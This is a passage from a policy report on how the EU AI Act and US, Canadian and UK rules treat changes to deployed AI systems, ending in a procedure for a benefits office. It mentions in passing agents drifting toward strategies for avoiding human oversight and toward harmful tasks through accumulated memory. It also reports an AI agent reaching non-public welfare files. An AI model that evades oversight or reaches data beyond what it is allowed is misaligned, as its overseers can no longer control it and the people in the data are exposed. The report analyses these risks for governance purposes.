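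The Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* web page, defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A new operating system or software architecture, for example, may affect compliance, according to the European Commission's *Recital 128*. After a substantial modification, the law treats the system as new and requires another conformity assessment.

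CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies this test to a retailer that buys software for ranking job applicants. (CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a think tank. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave the series support or input, but CERRE says they bear no responsibility for its contents.) If the retailer also uses the software to choose employees for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings, that is likely to be a substantial modification. Other cases are harder:

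- The retailer retrains the model on the last 12 months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It lowers the cut-off for the shortlist using the supplier's own settings, without changing any code.
- The supplier replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

Whether a change counts as planned depends largely on what the first assessment covered. If the provider had assessed thresholds from 0.6 to 0.8, the benefits office could lower its threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 as a planned change. Lowering it to 0.5 would be outside the plan, and if that affected compliance, the office itself could become the provider of a new high-risk system. It would then have to carry out the conformity assessment, a legal responsibility it may not have expected, perhaps without access to the training data.

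According to the European Commission's Blue Guide to product rules, which CERRE cites, organisations doing a new assessment need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect. Those aspects are hard to identify, because a new document reader can affect a scorer that nobody has changed.

### Learning, feedback and monitoring

The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release: changes to them are not a substantial modification if the provider determined the changes in advance and assessed them in the first conformity assessment. For example, a provider might state that its scorer will update itself every month and that the rate of wrongful flags will never differ by more than two percentage points between men and women. An update that led to a difference of 4 points would then fall outside the plan.

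Under a separate provision, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take measures against any feedback loops that remain.

This provision may not cover a common kind of feedback loop, because Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which does not obviously include a developer retraining a model once a year. Yearly retraining was enough to distort the invented clinic's model, and there was a similar risk with Scotland's emergency admission score. A public body should therefore ask about feedback whenever the training records contain the results of earlier decisions, even if the system does not learn automatically.

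After releasing a high-risk system, providers have to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. The requirement to cover these interactions is the clearest acknowledgement in the Act that a connected system can cause problems. Organisations that use a high-risk system have to monitor it according to the provider's instructions and report risks. Public bodies also have to assess its likely effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and update the assessment if it becomes outdated.

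Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for listed uses, such as decisions about benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
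| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities, even if they have not changed |

A system already in use when the duties begin is exempt until the 2030 deadline unless its design changes significantly. If the office introduced its scorer in November 2027, it could have until August 2030 to comply, but the duties would apply at once if it redesigned the scorer in January 2028. This gives the office a reason to postpone improvements for up to 32 months, even if its claimants are changing quickly and the old scorer is making more mistakes. A new benefits law or a sharp rise in self-employed claimants would not end the exemption, because neither changes the system's design.

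### Drift that nobody planned

It is unclear how the test applies to an agent that changes gradually as it works. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three cases.

- Anticipated adaptation includes choosing from a documented set of tools, using information from earlier in a session and retrieving documents. It is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it.
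- Continuous learning changes the model's weights or decision boundaries. If the provider did not assess this beforehand, it may be a substantial modification.
- Emergent drift includes new ways of using tools, memory that gradually shifts what the agent does, and strategies for avoiding human oversight. Nannini and colleagues consider this the hardest case.

The line between the first and last cases is not always clear. A provider may foresee that an agent will retrieve its own notes but not how those notes will change its behaviour. In the experiments described earlier, notes from harmless tasks made agents more likely to carry out harmful tasks. If a provider's assessment records only that the agent has a memory, the provider has not anticipated this change in behaviour.

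The older product rules don't settle the question. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Blue Guide treats updated software as a new product if three conditions are met: the update changes its functions, type or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, the hazard has changed or the risk has increased, and someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service. An agent that accumulates notes has no single update, and nobody supplies it again. Its operator could therefore argue that it was never modified, even if it now behaves quite differently.

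Nannini and colleagues reject this way out. They argue that if a provider can't trace how a high-risk agent has drifted, it can't show that the agent still meets the requirements on accuracy, oversight and record-keeping, so the agent cannot lawfully be on the market. They described this as the current law in April 2026, before the postponement, and its practical effect now depends on the later dates. CERRE is more permissive about learning that stays within assessed limits. The two readings conflict only over agents for which nobody has set measurable limits.

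The stricter reading seems better for public bodies, because otherwise an office could avoid reassessment by not measuring change. But the paper overstates how well anyone can measure change. It cites Rath's Agent Stability Index as empirical evidence that drift is measurable, although Rath's results came from a simulation.

Nannini and colleagues propose, as a minimum, dated snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and rules, comparison with the baseline, and a written procedure for deciding whether a change is substantial. The snapshots may conflict with data protection law. According to the same paper, Spain's data protection authority wants agents' memories separated between users and purposes, kept for strictly limited periods and designed so that people can have their data erased. If the letter-writing assistant's notes describe claimants, the office can't keep them indefinitely as they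 are. It could remove personal details first, or store the assistant's outputs on invented test claims instead of the notes.

An agent's purpose can drift too. CERRE points out that an agent connected to an organisation's systems may begin contributing to a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it. For instance, the letter-writing assistant might start suggesting which claims should be checked. The Act's rule on changes of purpose is written for changes made by a person or company, so it fits this case badly.

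### A planned update that disturbs its neighbours

CERRE also describes a hypothetical hospital with four AI systems from different suppliers. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. Systems B and C both use that risk rating, B to suggest doses of anaesthetic and C to monitor patients on the ward for deterioration. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds.

The supplier of A recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The supplier had declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But C sets more sensitive alarms for patients whom A rates as high-risk. Suppose A used to rate 300 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk and now rates 200 that way. If all 200 were among the original 300, 100 patients who would have had sensitive alarms now have less sensitive ones. C's supplier tested C with A's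 old ratings and has not changed it since.

No single supplier has made a substantial modification, but the hospital's care has changed. The monitoring duty might lead A's supplier to examine the effect on C, but only if the supplier knows that C exists. The hospital is the only party certain to know about all four systems, but the test for substantial modification doesn't require it to assess them together.

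Official guidance may eventually fill part of this gap. According to CERRE, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that separate draft guidelines on high-risk classification cover interconnected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. Those guidelines could bring more chains of systems under the Act, but classifying a chain as high-risk does not determine who has to retest it when one system in it changes.

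### Approving changes before they happen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more developed method for planned updates. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new application. The next table applies the plan's three parts to a hypothetical program that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays.

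| Part of the plan | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | What may change? | Retraining on images from two additional types of scanner |
| Modification protocol | How will the manufacturer make and test each change? | The new version must find at least 94% of collapsed lungs in images kept out of training, with results reported by age and sex |
| Impact assessment | What are the benefits and risks, and how will the manufacturer control the risks? | Better results on new scanners might come with worse results on old ones, so the test includes both |

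If the retrained version finds only 91% of collapsed lungs, below the required 94%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The plan also doesn't cover adding pneumonia detection, or using the program on children when the FDA authorised it for adults. If a version fails, the manufacturer can't lower the 94% requirement on its own, since that would change what the FDA approved.

The numbers in the protocol should be chosen as carefully as the list of changes. If the test set contains 200 collapsed lungs, a measured detection rate of 94% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so a version that actually finds 92% of them could easily pass. The plan should state the size of the test set and guard against small losses that add up over several updates.

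A public body could use the same method for a benefits scorer, even where no regulator requires it. The office and its supplier would agree which changes are routine, what tests those must pass and which need a new decision by the director. This would make routine updates faster without leaving the supplier to decide what counts as routine. But a plan covers only changes that its author controls. The X-ray program's plan would not authorise a scanner manufacturer to alter the images its scanners produce, just as the plan for System A didn't protect System C.

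### Government rules in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, sets rules for US federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies have to test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and offer people a way to appeal. The monitoring must be able to detect changes in the system, its context of use and its data. It would therefore need to cover a new document reader that alters the scorer's inputs, even if the scorer stayed the same.

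The memorandum gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to apply these practices to existing high-impact systems. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Because of these waivers, a system still in use may not have met every requirement.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using an automated decision system. This questionnaire determines how strict the safeguards must be. Departments must review the assessment on a schedule and when the system's functionality or scope changes. An update to a connected database would not clearly count as such a change, but departments must also monitor outcomes, which could reveal the update's effect.

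For bought-in software, the directive requires the government to retain the right to access and test the system, including all released versions of proprietary components. With that right, an office could investigate a decision made in March even if the supplier had changed the software in June. Departments must also explain a decision to the people it affects and tell them how to challenge it.

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published in September 2026, assumes that AI systems have no "final version" to validate against. It warns that new inputs, model updates, different uses and external events can create risks. It recommends naming an accountable person, keeping an inventory of models and setting alerts for when live performance differs from test results. It also tells teams to ask what happens if third-party data or software fails.

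The cross-government testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, goes further on changes in a system's surroundings. If a business process changes or a new data source appears, a model may need an update, which should then be retested and formally approved. The framework also recommends testing the whole path from a user's input to the final outcome, including databases and other connected services. Such a test could have revealed that the benefits office's document reader was recording unreadable rents as zero.

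Both UK documents are guidance and leave teams considerable discretion. Some of the Toolkit's examples suit a government department better than a claimant. The Toolkit's impact scale rates a cost to citizens of less than £1,000 as "negligible" without saying whether this is per person or in total. If the benefits office applied it per person, a family's loss of £900 in rent support would count as negligible. The office should set its own scale. Equality and data protection law still bind UK public bodies whatever score they choose.

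| Rule | What counts as a change | Who must act | Does a change in a connected system trigger anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | The provider, or whoever made the change | No new assessment by itself, but providers' monitoring covers interaction with other AI where relevant |
| FDA change plan | A modification to the device, inside or outside the approved plan | The manufacturer | Only if the plan or another device rule covers it |
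| US memorandum M-25-21 | A change in the system, its context or its data | The federal agency | Yes, monitoring must be able to detect it if it affects the data or context |
| Canadian directive | A change in functionality or scope | The federal department | Not expressly, but monitoring of outcomes may reveal it |
| UK guidance | A change in data, models, use or business processes | The project team and its named owners | Yes, as a recommendation |

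The product rules define most precisely when a system must be reassessed, but they mainly cover changes to the product itself. The rules for government agencies cover more of the system's surroundings and let each agency decide how large a change must be to require reassessment. A public body that wants to detect the changes described in earlier sections needs the broader coverage of the agency rules and its own thresholds for reassessment.

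### Notice that comes too late

These duties help little if nobody tells the public body what has happened. In June 2026, an outside company's AI agent reportedly reached non-public files at Services Australia, which administers Australian welfare payments, and the government learned of this only in September. The incident involved access and is not evidence of drift. But a public body that hears of an event three months later has had no chance to contain it, and may already have deleted the logs it needs to investigate.

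The benefits office can reduce this risk through its contracts. It could ask suppliers for advance notice of planned changes, a dated name for each version and a period in which both the old and new versions are available. It could require them to report faults and unauthorised access within a few days of discovery, even if they are still investigating. It could also require them to pass on notices from their own suppliers, since the company that leases the document reader to the office may rent the model inside it from another company.

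The old and new versions have to overlap for long enough for the office to run its own tests. As calculated earlier, detecting a fall from 95% to 91% in the share of letters with some feature takes about 640 letters from each version. If only a person can judge that feature and staff can read 40 letters a week, checking the new version takes 16 weeks, so thirty days' notice would not be enough.

A small office may be unable to get such terms from a large supplier. It could buy jointly with other councils, or choose a model it can run itself. If the supplier refuses to give notice, the office can still limit what the model does, for example by having a program insert the appeal deadline into each letter.

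### A procedure for the benefits office

If the office is in an EU country and its scorer is a high-risk system, the AI Act will require some measures once its duties apply. The following table separates these from measures that are only proposals in this report. National law may require some of the proposed measures.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Keep a register of components and connected systems | Proposal |
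| Give competent staff the authority to oversee the scorer | Legal duty |
| Name an owner for every connection | Proposal |
| Put notice and version terms in the office's contracts | Proposal |
| Reassess the scorer after a substantial modification | Legal duty of the provider, which may be the office if it made the change |
| Retest after other changes | Proposal, although monitoring is a legal duty |
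| Explain the scorer's role in a decision when the person affected asks | Legal duty for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects |
| Look for past decisions affected by a fault and reopen them | Proposal |

Further up the supply chain, the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with its component suppliers about information and technical access. The European Union's July amendments allow authorities to punish breaches of this rule with fines. The office can ask the scorer's provider whether these agreements cover notice of updates.

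The register should describe connections, because a list of models would not have shown that the scorer depends on how the reader treats blanks. The document reader's entry might record its current version, the units of each figure, how it marks a missing value, which systems use its output and when the office last tested them together. The named owner receives the supplier's notices and has the authority to stop an update. The register should also list the home inspection team that copies risk scores from a log. The office can find such users by checking who has access to its files.

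The office also needs triggers for re-verification. Some are events, such as a new version, a redesigned form or a change in benefits law. Others are measurements, which have to allow for chance. If the scorer normally flags 10% of 200 weekly claims, the expected number is 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.2. An alarm for anything outside 8% to 12% would go off in more than a quarter of weeks with no real change, and staff would soon ignore it. Limits of about 4% and 16% would rarely cause a false alarm in a single week, and the office could use the slower tests described earlier to find smaller changes.

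Public bodies need a separate trigger for equality checks, and one check is not enough, as the reversal of bias in Amsterdam's welfare pilot shows. Offices often lack the data for these checks because they do not record characteristics such as ethnicity. The European Union's July amendments let organisations using high-risk systems process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

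### Reopening past decisions

Correcting a fault protects future claimants but does not help those already affected. Suppose the document reader began recording unreadable rents as zero on 3 May and the office found out on 14 June. At 200 claims a week, the office decided about 1,200 claims in those six weeks. If 5% of them show no rent instead of the usual 1%, the office has 60 claims to examine, and about 48 of those are probably wrong.

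1. Establish when the fault began. If nobody knows, go back to the last test that would have detected it.
2. Find the claims that could be affected, using the stored versions and inputs.
3. Run the original papers through the corrected system and compare the results.
4. Have a caseworker review every claim whose score, check or payment would have been different.
5. Tell the claimants what went wrong, pay what the office owes them and give them a new period in which to appeal.

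The first step can determine how many decisions the office has to search. If the office didn't know about 3 May and its last test from paper to payment was on 1 March, it would have to search 15 weeks of decisions, or about 3,000 claims. More frequent tests therefore reduce the work of a later correction, as do good records. The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but a fault may take longer than that to discover. The office might keep the records until the period for appeals or repayment ends, if data protection law allows.

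Waiting for claimants to appeal is not a good substitute. A person whose payment is late has no way of knowing that a computer read her rent as zero, and her deadline to appeal may pass before the office discovers the fault.

A review may also find people who were paid too much. National law may restrict or require recovery of the money. Where the office has a choice, it could correct underpayments automatically and leave overpayments alone if the claimant acted in good faith, because the office caused the mistake and many families will have spent the money on rent.

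### Cost and staff

The most practical objection is that small offices can't do all this. If four suppliers each release six updates a year and each update takes two days to test and record, the office needs 48 working days a year, or about a fifth of a full-time post. Random checks of claims and any reopened decisions would add to that. Staff who can read both a contract and a test result are also hard to find, and keeping registers leaves them less time for claimants.

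Sharing the work of testing would help councils. If 30 councils lease the same document reader, one of them or a national body can test each new version for all of them. Each council still has to test its own connections, because one may use weekly rents and another monthly. Under the European Union's July amendments, the Commission must pay particular attention to local public authorities when it writes its guidelines. This could lead to simpler forms, but it would not give councils more staff.

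Another objection is that strict rules discourage improvement. If every update requires weeks of tests and signatures, the office will postpone updates, including security patches and corrections that claimants need. Agreeing on routine changes in advance partly solves this problem. The office can also match the checks to the possible harm, with a short automatic test for a spelling correction in the letters and a full test for any change that affects who gets paid.

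Some offices will still lack the resources to do the minimum: know what their system depends on, notice when it changes and correct its decisions. For them, choosing claims to check by a simple written rule or at random may be better than using a scorer. Either method would catch fewer overpayments per check than a good scorer, but staff could explain it to a claimant and would know when it had changed.
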